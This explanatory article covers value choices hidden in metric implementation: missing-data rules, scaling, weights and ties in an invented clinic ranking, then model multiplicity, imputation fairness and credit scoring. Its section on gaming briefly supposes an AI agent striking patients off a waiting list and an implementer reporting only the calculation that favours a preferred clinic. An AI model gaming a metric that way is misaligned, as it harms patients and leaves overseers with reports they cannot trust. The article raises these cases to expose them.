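# Hidden value choices when AI systems implement human-specified metrics

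## What a metric leaves for its implementer to decide

A metric is a rule that turns data into a score, a rank or a decision. Lenders use metrics to decide who can borrow, and hospitals use them to decide who is next in line for a donated organ. People usually choose the metric, but AI systems increasingly compute it. Turning the chosen metric into a computation requires many smaller decisions. Some of these change who gets the loan or the organ, and the person who chose the metric may never learn that anyone made them.

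The specification is what the person in charge has said about the metric, in words or formulas. An implementation choice is a decision that someone must make to compute the metric but that the specification does not settle. A specification is incomplete when it allows several reasonable implementations with different results. Many implementation choices affect nobody, such as the order in which a program reads its files. Others are value choices, which change who gains or loses and cannot be settled by evidence alone. It is harder to say exactly where the line between the two falls, but the later cases help to answer that question.

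The implementer used to be a programmer or statistician, but is now often an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, writing and running code or using tools. An agent cannot produce a ranking until every gap in the specification is filled. For each gap, it can escalate, which means asking a person with authority over the choice, or it can decide for itself. If it decides for itself and leaves the choice out of its report, it has made a silent decision.

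The implementer of almost any metric that combines several measures has to decide what to do about missing data, how to put different units on one scale, how much each measure counts, and how to order cases with equal scores. A small invented example shows all four choices.

A regional health manager has money to send extra staff to one clinic, perhaps two. She asks an agent to rank three clinics by need, using waiting time on a scale of 0 to 100 days, staff vacancies on a scale of 0 to 50%, and complaints on a scale of 0 to 50 per 1,000 visits. She wants the three measures weighted equally. Clinic B has not reported a figure for complaints.

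| Clinic | Waiting time (days) | Staff vacancies | Complaints per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5% | 10 |
| B | 40 | 40% | missing |
| C | 50 | 25% | 37 |

The agent divides each figure by the top of its scale. Clinic A gets 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.40. Clinic C gets 0.50, 0.50 and 0.74, which average 0.58. Clinic B gets 0.40, 0.80 and a blank.

### Missing data

A missing-data rule determines what the implementer does when a value is absent. The agent could drop the case, which would remove Clinic B from the ranking and from consideration for staff. It could drop only the missing item and reweight the rest, so that B's two known scores count for half each. It could also fill the blank with an estimate (imputation), such as the mean of the other clinics, B's own figure from last year, or a prediction based on clinics of similar size. Or the agent could penalise the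 gap to encourage clinics to report, which in a ranking by need means scoring the missing item as zero, because a low score means less help.

With reweighting, B scores (0.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.60 and comes first, ahead of C at 0.58. If the missing value is filled in with the mean of the other two clinics, 23.5 complaints per 1,000 or 0.47 on the scale, B scores 0.557 and C comes first. With a score of zero instead, B falls to 0.40, level with A, and C is again first.

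Each rule amounts to a guess about B's complaints. Reweighting has the same effect as assuming that B's complaints score equals the average of its other two scores, which works out at 30 per 1,000. Filling the blank with the mean puts the figure at 23.5, and filling it with zero treats B as having had no complaints. B overtakes C at any figure above 27, so the manager could settle the ranking by phoning the clinic, if the clinic has the figure. If it doesn't, the reason matters, because a clinic with 40% of its posts empty may have nobody free to log complaints, and then both the mean and zero probably understate its need.

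An implementer can adopt one of these rules without noticing, by choosing between two Excel formulas that most people would think are equivalent. The built-in average function skips blank cells, so it gives B 0.60. Adding the three cells and dividing by three counts the blank as zero and gives 0.40.

### Normalization

Days, percentages and complaints cannot go into one total until someone has converted them to a common scale. This conversion is normalization. The manager fixed the end points of each scale in advance. Had she named only the three measures, the agent might well have used the smallest and largest values in the data, a common method known as min-max scaling:

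(value − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)

The longest wait among the three clinics then scores 1 and the shortest scores 0, and the same goes for vacancies and complaints. Clinic A gets 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. Clinic B gets 0 and 1, which average 0.50 after reweighting. Clinic C gets 0.20, 0.57 and 1, an average of 0.59. C comes first, although the same missing-data rule put B first on the manager's scales.

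The change of scale altered how much waiting counts relative to vacancies. Ten extra days of waiting count as much as five percentage points of vacancies on the manager's scales, but as much as seven on the sample's own scales. Min-max scaling also makes each clinic's score depend on which other clinics are in the list. B has a 40-day wait and scores zero for waiting because the other two clinics are slower. If a fourth clinic with a 10-day wait is added, B's waiting score rises to 0.375 although nothing at B has changed.

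An implementer can instead express each value as its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread). Extreme cases stay extreme, but the scores also shift with the sample. Replacing the values with ranks keeps one extreme value from distorting the result, but it treats a gap of one day the same as a gap of fifty.

### Weights and the aggregation rule

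A weight sets how much one measure counts in the total. The manager asked for equal weights. Suppose she had left them open and the agent, reasoning that patients care most about waiting, had given waiting time 60% and the other two measures 20% each. Clinic A would score 0.60, C would score 0.548, and B, reweighted so that its two known measures count 75% and 25%, would score 0.50. Clinic A would get the staff, although it ranked last under every earlier method (tied for last when the missing value was set to zero).

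Whether a long wait should matter three times as much as an empty post depends on what the manager wants the extra staff to achieve, so checking the facts cannot settle it. Choosing equal weights is still a judgment about the relative importance of the two. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale used for each measure. If the manager had let waiting time run from 0 to 200 days, every wait would have scored half as much, and equal weights would have given waiting half its present influence.

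The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the components. The calculations above use the arithmetic mean, in which a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. A geometric mean takes the root of the scores' product (the cube root, for three measures), which lowers the result for clinics with uneven scores. With the manager's scales and B reweighted, Clinic A drops to 0.26 because its need lies almost wholly in its waiting list. C scores 0.570 and ranks just above B, which scores 0.566. Both formulas give the three measures equal weight, and the manager's instruction fits either one. The choice also interacts with the missing-data rule. If the agent enters a zero for B's complaints and then uses a geometric mean, B scores zero regardless of its vacancies.

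### Tie-breaking

When the agent enters a zero for B's complaints, A and B tie at 0.40. If the manager has money for two clinics, C gets the first share, and a tie-breaking rule decides whether A or B gets the second. She could draw lots or split the money. She could also use one of the measures to break the tie, but she would then have to choose which one, because A wins on waiting time and B wins on vacancies.

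If nobody chooses a rule for ties, the software still produces an order. Computers store most decimals as close approximations, so a program that adds the scores in the ordinary way gets 1.2000000000000002 for B and 1.2 for A, which puts B ahead. If the program rounds these totals before sorting, A and B tie. Many sorting functions keep tied items in their original order, which puts A ahead because it is listed earlier in the file. Rounding can also create ties, since B's 0.60 and C's 0.58 both become 0.6 when rounded to one decimal place.

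| How the agent computes the score | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's scales, equal weights, B reweighted | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | B |
| The same, with B's blank filled by the mean | 0.40 | 0.557 | 0.58 | C |
| The same, with B's blank set to zero | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | C |
| Min-max scaling on the sample, B reweighted | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 | C |
| 60% weight on waiting time, B reweighted | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.548 | A |
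| Geometric mean, B reweighted | 0.26 | 0.566 | 0.570 | C |

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In a 2013 paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much a rule as simple as a speed limit leaves for its implementer to decide. They asked 52 programmers to automate its enforcement. Each worked separately and wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

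The on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius recorded the driving data over a trip of about an hour. The researchers built a second file by hand to give the speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks to do the task. The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and talked the group through it.

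Everyone in the experiment had exact figures for the car's speed and the speed limit, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) drew on the experiment in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, writing that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in the one-hour trip. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

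Much of the difference came from how programmers counted offences. This question rarely arises for a police officer with a speed gun, but a sensor records speed continuously, so a driver who stays over the limit for a minute produces a long run of readings. A programmer can treat each reading as an offence or the whole run as one, and can also decide whether a longer run is a worse offence. Programmers also differed in how far over the limit they let drivers go. Police officers usually allow five to ten miles per hour, and on hills the test car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Without a small tolerance, a program would ticket the driver for this.

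The written specification reduced the differences in the third group but did not remove them, and because those programmers also had a spoken briefing, the reduction can't be attributed to the document alone. The full range across the 52 programs also doesn't measure disagreement about a single instruction, since the programmers asked to implement the law's intent had good reason to forgive small excesses. The researchers concluded that results will vary widely unless a legislature or an enforcement agency takes precautions such as drafting a software specification and testing the programs rigorously. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the programmers were asked afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the exception said yes on condition that she could build in a backdoor for herself.

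These programmers disagreed about what counts as one offence and how much excess to forgive, though they had no blanks to fill and no measures to weight. The four kinds of choice in the clinic example are therefore common but not a complete list.

The programmers had no legal training, but experienced coders diverge as well. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic. No rule matched exactly across the coders. When the researchers compared meaning instead of wording, the coders agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. Some of that gap must reflect coding style, and two rules that look different can still give the same answer in court. Still, agreement on vocabulary seems to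 matter a good deal. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that legally trained coders of the Act diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms.

Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, applied competing readings of the Italian electoral law's counting rules to the votes of the 2022 general election. Different deputies won seats under different readings, and Coppola traced every affected seat to a named person. One reading reproduced the official result, so the officials who counted the votes had made a choice too.

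Such choices can go unnoticed for years. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speed-limit experiment, the law professor Harry Surden gave the example of TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their tax returns. Its design involves many judgments about what tax law means, and according to Robohub's summary of Surden's account, the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

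### Incomplete specifications, bugs and gaming

A surprising result may also come from a bug, which is a departure from something the specification does settle. The health manager set the vacancy scale at 0 to 50%, so a program that divides vacancies by 100 instead of 50 is wrong, regardless of anyone's views on fairness. With B reweighted, this mistake gives B 0.40 and C 0.50, and C comes first. C would also come first if the agent had applied her scales correctly and filled B's blank with the mean. She cannot tell from the ranking whether an error or a choice put C first, so she would have to read the code or ask how the agent computed it.

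Bugs of this kind are common when people turn rules into software. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched fifteen teams translate an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool for the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped build them. The participants did not notice the errors. Escher and colleagues also cite a Colorado benefits system whose programmers added a test that was not in the law. The system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a word that appeared in no legal text or supporting guidance.

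Bugs and incomplete specifications need different repairs. A tester can find a bug by comparing the program's output with what the specification requires. With an incomplete specification, the tester has nothing to compare against because, as Coppola puts it for the electoral law, the text does not determine which function the program should compute. Someone has to finish the specification, since more careful programming will not help. Implementers can search for such gaps in advance. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Vernie and Grabmair had language models turn provisions of EU law into formal rules. They then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find the inputs on which the models' versions disagreed. A person still has to look at each disagreement, because it may expose either an open question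 in the law or a mistake by one model.

A program can also work as its makers intended and still differ from a clear rule. *Inside Baseball* (2026) documents a deliberate gap of this kind in the automated system for calling balls and strikes. A more detailed rule or better testing would not close the gap, because the system's builders intended it.

Gaming is different again because it involves a motive. Someone games a metric by improving the score without improving, or truthfully reporting, what the metric is supposed to measure. An AI agent told to cut waiting times could do this by striking patients off the list. An incomplete specification makes gaming easier. Suppose the staff at Clinic B know that their true complaint rate is 15 per 1,000 and that the agent reweights when a figure is missing. B scores 0.50 and loses to C if they report the rate, but scores 0.60 and wins if they leave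 it blank.

The implementer can also game the metric. A person or agent that prefers one clinic could run all six calculations in the table and report only the one that puts that clinic first. The code for that calculation would be the same as if the implementer had chosen the method in good faith without looking at the alternatives.

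## Machine learning models that pass the same test but behave differently

The health manager's agent worked from a formula that a person could read line by line. Many metrics now come from machine learning instead. A developer chooses a target to predict, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and gathers past cases with known outcomes. The developer also chooses the type of model, which is a formula that predicts the outcome from the rest of the record. A training program starts with random values for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the formula, and changes them in small steps to reduce the errors on the past cases.

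A model can do well on the cases it was trained on by memorising them. Developers therefore set some cases aside at random before training, score the finished model on them, and usually deploy the model with the best score. The score is an average over cases much like the training data. Two models can reach the same average while making different mistakes, and they can differ much more on kinds of cases that the test doesn't contain. When several models tie, the specification doesn't determine which one to use, so the outcome depends on incidental settings such as the random seed, a number that typically fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training cases.

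### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought this problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when, with the same data and type of model, it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified because many pairs of numbers solve it.

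One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknown numbers. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the observed rate is 0.1. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 fits, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. With the first pair, the outbreak peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and with the second, about 30%. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so the forecast depends on which starting values the fitting program happened to use.

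To look for underspecification in larger models, the researchers trained the same type of model several times, changing only an arbitrary setting, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests to measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. A stress test can compare accuracy across subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. If all the models do equally badly, the likely cause is a mismatch between the training data and the new conditions, but if their results vary, the training procedure didn't determine the behaviour being tested.

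In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was of little use in predicting its score on the pixelated one.

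The medical experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network variants. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale that combines the share of injuries a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But hospital records also reflect the habits of staff, who order routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other hours for patients who worry them. A model can learn from the hour of a test as well as its result, and those habits may differ at another hospital.

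The researchers shifted the time of day in every test record and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more across the 15 models. They also compared two models that differed only in their seed. One was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one model were for different patients, or different moments in a patient's stay, than those that flipped in the other. Some sensitivity is reasonable, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information, but that cannot explain why two models with the same design and data differ so much.

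Social stereotypes can also vary with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation tracked the real share of women in each job, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. They also found that ten versions of a model for diagnosing skin conditions varied in accuracy within skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

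### Equal accuracy, different people

Many equally accurate models can also decide individual cases differently, even ordinary cases of the kind they were built for. This is called model multiplicity. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

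Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to visit patients whom a model flags as likely to return within 30 days. Two models do equally well on an invented test set of six patients.

| Patient | Returned to hospital | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Visit | Visit |
| 2 | Yes | Visit | No visit |
| 3 | Yes | No visit | Visit |
| 4 | No | No visit | Visit |
| 5 | No | Visit | No visit |
| 6 | No | No visit | No visit |

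Each model predicts correctly for four of the six patients, misses one who returned, and leads to one unnecessary visit. A manager who compares accuracy, missed cases or total visits will find no difference, but four of the patients would be treated differently if the hospital switched models.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree in this way. They can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of cases. Real models tend to disagree less than the maximum because they share many of their mistakes. The 50 image classifiers were each wrong about 24% of the time, and pairs of them disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs.

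Whether two models count as equally accurate depends on how large a difference one chooses to ignore. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a formal definition in which two models exhibit multiplicity if their performance differs by no more than a chosen tolerance while another property, such as their predictions or fairness, differs by more than a second tolerance. Widening the first tolerance admits more models, so a developer who would give up half a point of accuracy for a fairer model has more to choose from than one who would give up none.

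Equally accurate models disagree most about people near the cutoff between acceptance and rejection, and this disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups, according to research reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026). An applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one would accept can reasonably ask why the first model was used. But *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the freedom to choose among equally accurate models as a way to find fairer lending models.

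### Filling in missing data

Unlike a random seed, the treatment of missing data is often connected with particular groups of people, because some groups have more gaps in their records than others. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of a survey of US high school students and their parents. On questions about a second caregiver, students from under-represented minorities had 15% more missing values than White and Asian students, partly because more of them lived with a single parent.

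Jeong and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest kind of imputation, in which the implementer fills every blank with the same number. They assume that blanks occur at random within each group and that the implementer picks the number with the smallest average squared error. For two groups, A and B, the difference between their average errors is then

gap = |(p_B − p_A)(m_B − m_A)² + (Var_A − Var_B)|

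Here p is each group's share of all the blanks, m is the group's true mean, and Var is the group's variance, a measure of how widely its values spread.

Suppose a hospital has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and 10% of each group lack a blood test result. The true results average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a variance of 25 in both. Group A accounts for 80 of the 100 missing results, so the single fill-in value that minimizes the average squared error is 58. This is two points below the average for A and eight points above the average for B. The average squared error is 25 + 2² = 29 for A and 25 + 8² = 89 for B, a gap of 60. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

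| Invented case | Number filled in | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 58 | 29 | 89 | 60 |
| Both groups average 60 | 60 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Variance in B is 45 | 58 | 29 | 109 | 80 |
| 40% of B lack a result | 55 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the starting case, both groups have the same rate of missing data, but B gets much worse estimates because it is smaller. In the last row, B's missing rate quadruples, so its patients supply half the blanks, the filled-in number moves towards them and the gap disappears. But B's patients are worse off, because the hospital now has guesses for 40% of them and their average error across the whole group rises from 8.9 to 20. The theorem measures error per blank, so an auditor who relied on it alone would call the last case fair.

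One remedy based on the formula is to fill each group's blanks with that group's own mean, where the law allows it. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) showed in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that this can backfire when blanks do not occur at random. Suppose doctors weigh only those patients in a group who look heavy. The group's recorded weights average 90 kg, its unrecorded weights average 76 kg, and all recorded weights in the hospital average 78 kg. Filling the group's blanks with the hospital-wide mean then overestimates the missing weights by 2 kg on average, while using the group's own mean overestimates them by 14 kg.

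The researchers compared two ways of filling in missing values, using the mean for all patients or separate means for Black and non-Black patients. They used records of 36,296 intensive care patients from a widely used US database. The model used 67 laboratory tests from a patient's first day to predict who would die within the following week. The researchers assumed that the hospital could give priority care to 30% of patients, and they counted how many of the patients who died had been left out by the model. The two versions performed almost equally overall, scoring 0.745 and 0.744 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

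The model missed a smaller share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients when it used the overall mean, but a larger share when it used separate means. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to prefer either version, or to notice that it was choosing between them. The test set contained only about 3,600 patients, so probably few Black patients in it died within the week, and the size of each gap is uncertain.

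Without the missing values, nobody can check which method reconstructs them better. That depends on why staff ordered some tests and not others, which nobody can tell from the records alone. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10% of clinical machine learning papers stated their assumptions about missing data.

Imputation can also discard useful information. A blank answer to a question about drinking may be a sign of alcoholism, and filling it with an average removes that sign. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, proved that in some datasets this loss lowers the best accuracy any model can reach under a fairness constraint, regardless of the imputation method or the amount of data. In their experiments, adding a column that records whether each value was missing gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy. In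 the intensive care study, adding such columns to the most elaborate imputation method raised the overall score from 0.736 to 0.785, but when the researchers also adjusted the imputation for group membership, the columns widened the performance gaps between women and men and between publicly and privately insured patients.

Dropping incomplete records avoids imputation. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, found that several popular software packages for measuring fairness did this by default or required complete data. In the datasets they examined, the incomplete rows usually showed less difference between groups than the rest, so they warned that deleting those rows could remove the fairer part of the data.

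Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026, first released in 2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*. They created gaps at a rate of 50% in three standard datasets on credit risk, income and reoffending, then compared deletion with filling the gaps using the most common value, a regression estimate or values from the most similar records. Deletion most often gave the smallest differences between groups, while filling in the most common value or copying from similar records gave the largest. The type of model mattered in even more of the comparisons. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were generally the fairest and logistic regression the least fair.

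This only weakly supports a general rule of deleting incomplete records. Bhatti and colleagues removed them only from the training data and tested every model on complete records. A hospital or lender cannot drop a patient or applicant because their record has a gap. The study also left out multiple imputation, which fills each blank several times to reflect the uncertainty. An AI agent that cleans a dataset must choose among these same methods, and the research offers no default that is safe for every group.

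### Fairness scores across many pipelines

How to handle missing data is only one of the choices made in turning raw records into a fairness score. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices, run every combination and report the full range of results. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to algorithmic fairness, using US census data to predict who has public health insurance.

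The researchers varied nine design decisions, including whether the model could use race or sex, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to train and where to set the cutoff for a positive prediction. Each decision had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. They deliberately included steps, such as rescaling a column, that analysts take out of habit and don't regard as decisions.

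A second analysis varied only the evaluation. An auditor can compare the majority with all minorities combined or examine each group separately, include or exclude small groups, and test on everyone or on a subset such as residents of Los Angeles. These options allow 28 ways to score one finished model. Simson and colleagues found that the same model could receive vastly different fairness scores, so a developer could make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it. A multiverse analysis exposes such cherry-picking, provided someone other than the developer lists the options. The range of scores also depends on that list, and including a few indefensible options can make a sound result look fragile.

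In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code fixed and varied only how the computer did the arithmetic. Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same result as a more precise reference for all 204,204 decisions by a small language model, on three kinds of graphics processor. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and many of the people affected differed between the two. None of these changes reversed an audit verdict in the main tests.

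Heavier rounding had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger language model in an 8-bit format that makes it cheaper to operate, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the sexes in this rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the audit's limit of 5. The model failed again when they set the cutoff to select as many people as before, so it had not become fairer in any useful sense. They propose that auditors declare the acceptable settings in advance and report the range of results across them.

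### When data and constraints narrow the choice

Sometimes a tie between models shows only that the developer hasn't yet used enough evidence. In the epidemic example, clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would rule out one of the two forecasts. More case counts from the same early weeks would not, since both forecasts fit them equally well.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, measured what data and expert knowledge each contribute to predicting ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment, using records of 85,432 patients. Their first model sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, all else equal. They surveyed five clinicians and identified nine features, such as age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival. They then trained a second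 model constrained to follow these rules.

With the full training set of about 68,000 patients, both models scored 0.77 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in the intensive care study. The rules therefore removed medically implausible behaviour without lowering the score. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the rules improved the score. As Vallon and colleagues added patients, the difference between the two models' predictions shrank, then levelled off above zero. Extra data of the same kind seems to remove differences caused by small samples but not others.

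Constraints work best when people agree on how the model should behave. The clinicians could draw on shared knowledge of the disease. In the kidney study, a model trained without time stamps performed as well as the original, so a hospital that doesn't want predictions to depend on the hour of a test can use such a model with no apparent loss of accuracy. Medical knowledge is less help in choosing between the two imputation methods in the intensive care study, where someone has to decide how much it matters that missed patients differ between groups.

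More accurate models also have less room to disagree, as the ceiling in the six-patient example implies. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medical prediction, larger models made fewer conflicting predictions when the extra size improved accuracy. Higher accuracy reduces disagreement mainly on cases like those in the test. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier that was ten points more accurate on ordinary photographs, but its copies varied more on low-contrast images than the smaller model's copies did.

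A hospital can also run several equally good models and withhold a prediction when they disagree. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, this reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Doctors then have to decide those cases, and the hospital has to choose how much disagreement is enough to withhold a prediction.

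## Credit scores: missing histories and the choice among equally accurate models

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. In the United States, three private companies called credit bureaus keep files on most adults' borrowing, and firms such as FICO and VantageScore supply formulas that turn a file into a score. A lender can rely on that score alone or combine it with other information in its own model. Lenders have to decide how to handle missing data and how to choose among equally accurate models, and the law has already settled some of these choices.

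### How a scorecard treats a blank

Many scores come from a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about an applicant. To build one, an analyst takes the records of past borrowers and notes who repaid and who defaulted. The analyst picks characteristics, such as the age of the oldest account, and divides each into ranges. The points for a range depend on its odds of repayment, which are the number who repaid divided by the number who defaulted. On one common scale, each doubling of the odds is worth 20 points:

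points = 20 × log₂(odds in the range / odds among all borrowers)

With several characteristics, the analyst usually fits a logistic regression, which adjusts the points so that overlapping facts don't count twice. An applicant's score is a fixed starting value plus the points for each characteristic, and the lender decides what score is high enough for approval.

A missing value doesn't fall into any range, so someone has to decide how many points it gets. FICO's public dataset on home equity loans, released in 2018 for a competition on explaining machine learning models, describes 10,459 applicants with 23 characteristics each and marks absent values with negative numbers. A −9 means that the applicant has no bureau record or that nobody looked for one. A −8 means that the record contains no usable accounts or inquiries. A −7 means that the question doesn't apply. In the column for months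 since the last late payment, −7 marks people who have never paid late, which is a good sign. An AI agent that loads the file without the documentation could easily mistake these codes for ordinary whole numbers.

In an invented example, an analyst has data on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 800 repaid and 200 defaulted, and builds this part of the scorecard in three ways. The first gives each code its own category. The second treats the codes as numbers, which puts them in the range below 12 months. The third replaces the codes with the average for people who have paid late, say 20 months.

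| Last late payment | Repaid | Defaulted | Own category | Read as a number | Filled with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 months ago | 100 | 80 | −34 | +2 | −34 |
| 12 or more months ago | 200 | 60 | −5 | −5 | +11 |
| Never (−7) | 480 | 40 | +32 | +2 | +11 |
| No usable accounts (−8) | 20 | 20 | −40 | +2 | +11 |

If the codes are read as numbers, people who paid late last month fall in the same range as people who have never paid late, and both groups get more points than someone whose last late payment was years ago. If the codes are replaced with the average, someone who has never paid late gets no more points than someone who paid late long ago. The error is worse if the analyst builds the scorecard correctly but a later program misreads the codes when it scores new applicants. Someone who has never paid late then gets −34 points instead of +32, as if her odds of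 repaying were about a tenth of what they are.

Giving −7 its own category is plainly right, because the documentation explains what the code means. The −8 code is harder to handle, because its 40-point penalty was estimated from only 40 borrowers, who had been approved despite an empty record and may be unlike others with the same code. The analyst could instead assign zero points for the code and score these applicants on the rest of the application. A lender that wants to avoid losses has some reason to prefer the penalty, but it would lower the scores of young people and recent immigrants who have done nothing wrong. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't settle whether an empty record should count against someone.

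In 588 of FICO's records, every characteristic is coded −9. Researchers commonly delete these rows before training a model, but a lender that receives such an application still has to answer it.

### People without a score

Scoring firms often refuse to score a thin file. This refusal is also a rule for handling missing data, and a lender that requires a score will reject the applicant because of it. Each firm sets its own definition of too thin or too old, so the same person may have a score under one formula and none under another.

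The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that regulates consumer lending, calls adults with no credit file "credit invisible". In 2015 it estimated that 11% of adults were credit invisible in December 2010, and the figure became a standard reference. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) reported that this estimate was roughly double the correct figure.

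| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| File without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The CFPB cannot directly count people who have no credit file, so it subtracts the number of files from the number of adults in the census. Each file missing from the data therefore adds one person to the estimate of people without a file. The bureau's researchers had used a sample without knowing that it left out anyone whose file held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Adding these people to the sample cut the estimate by more than half.

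A second correction had the opposite effect. The original study had counted people as having a credit record even if their files contained only inquiries, which are entries made when a lender checks someone's credit. Such a file shows no history of using credit, so the CFPB reclassified these people as invisible. On the old data, this change alone would have raised the estimate from 11% to 12%.

The new figure also depends on implementation choices. One person can have several partial files, and counting each of them would understate the number of invisible people. The CFPB tries to remove the duplicates by discarding any file that disappears within four years, along with files that lack a birth year. If a genuine file disappears for some other reason, the CFPB counts its owner as invisible.

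The corrections moved millions of people from one group to another but only lowered the total share of adults without a score from 19.3% to 18.5%. By 2020 the share was 12.5%, or about 32 million people. Most of these people already had a credit file, so efforts to give people their first one would miss most of them. A lender can learn something from a file that holds only a debt in collection, though what it learns may not help the applicant.

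### Scores that are less precise for some groups

Even among people who have credit scores, a score based on two accounts is generally less accurate than one based on twenty. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters for US mortgages. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymized people to property deeds, lender records and a marketing dataset with socio-economic characteristics, and checked how well VantageScore 3.0 at the time of a mortgage application predicted later default.

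The researchers were also missing data, since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. As a substitute, they used whether the person repaid other debts, such as a car loan. This is reasonable because default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage among approved applicants, but the relationship can't be checked for rejected ones.

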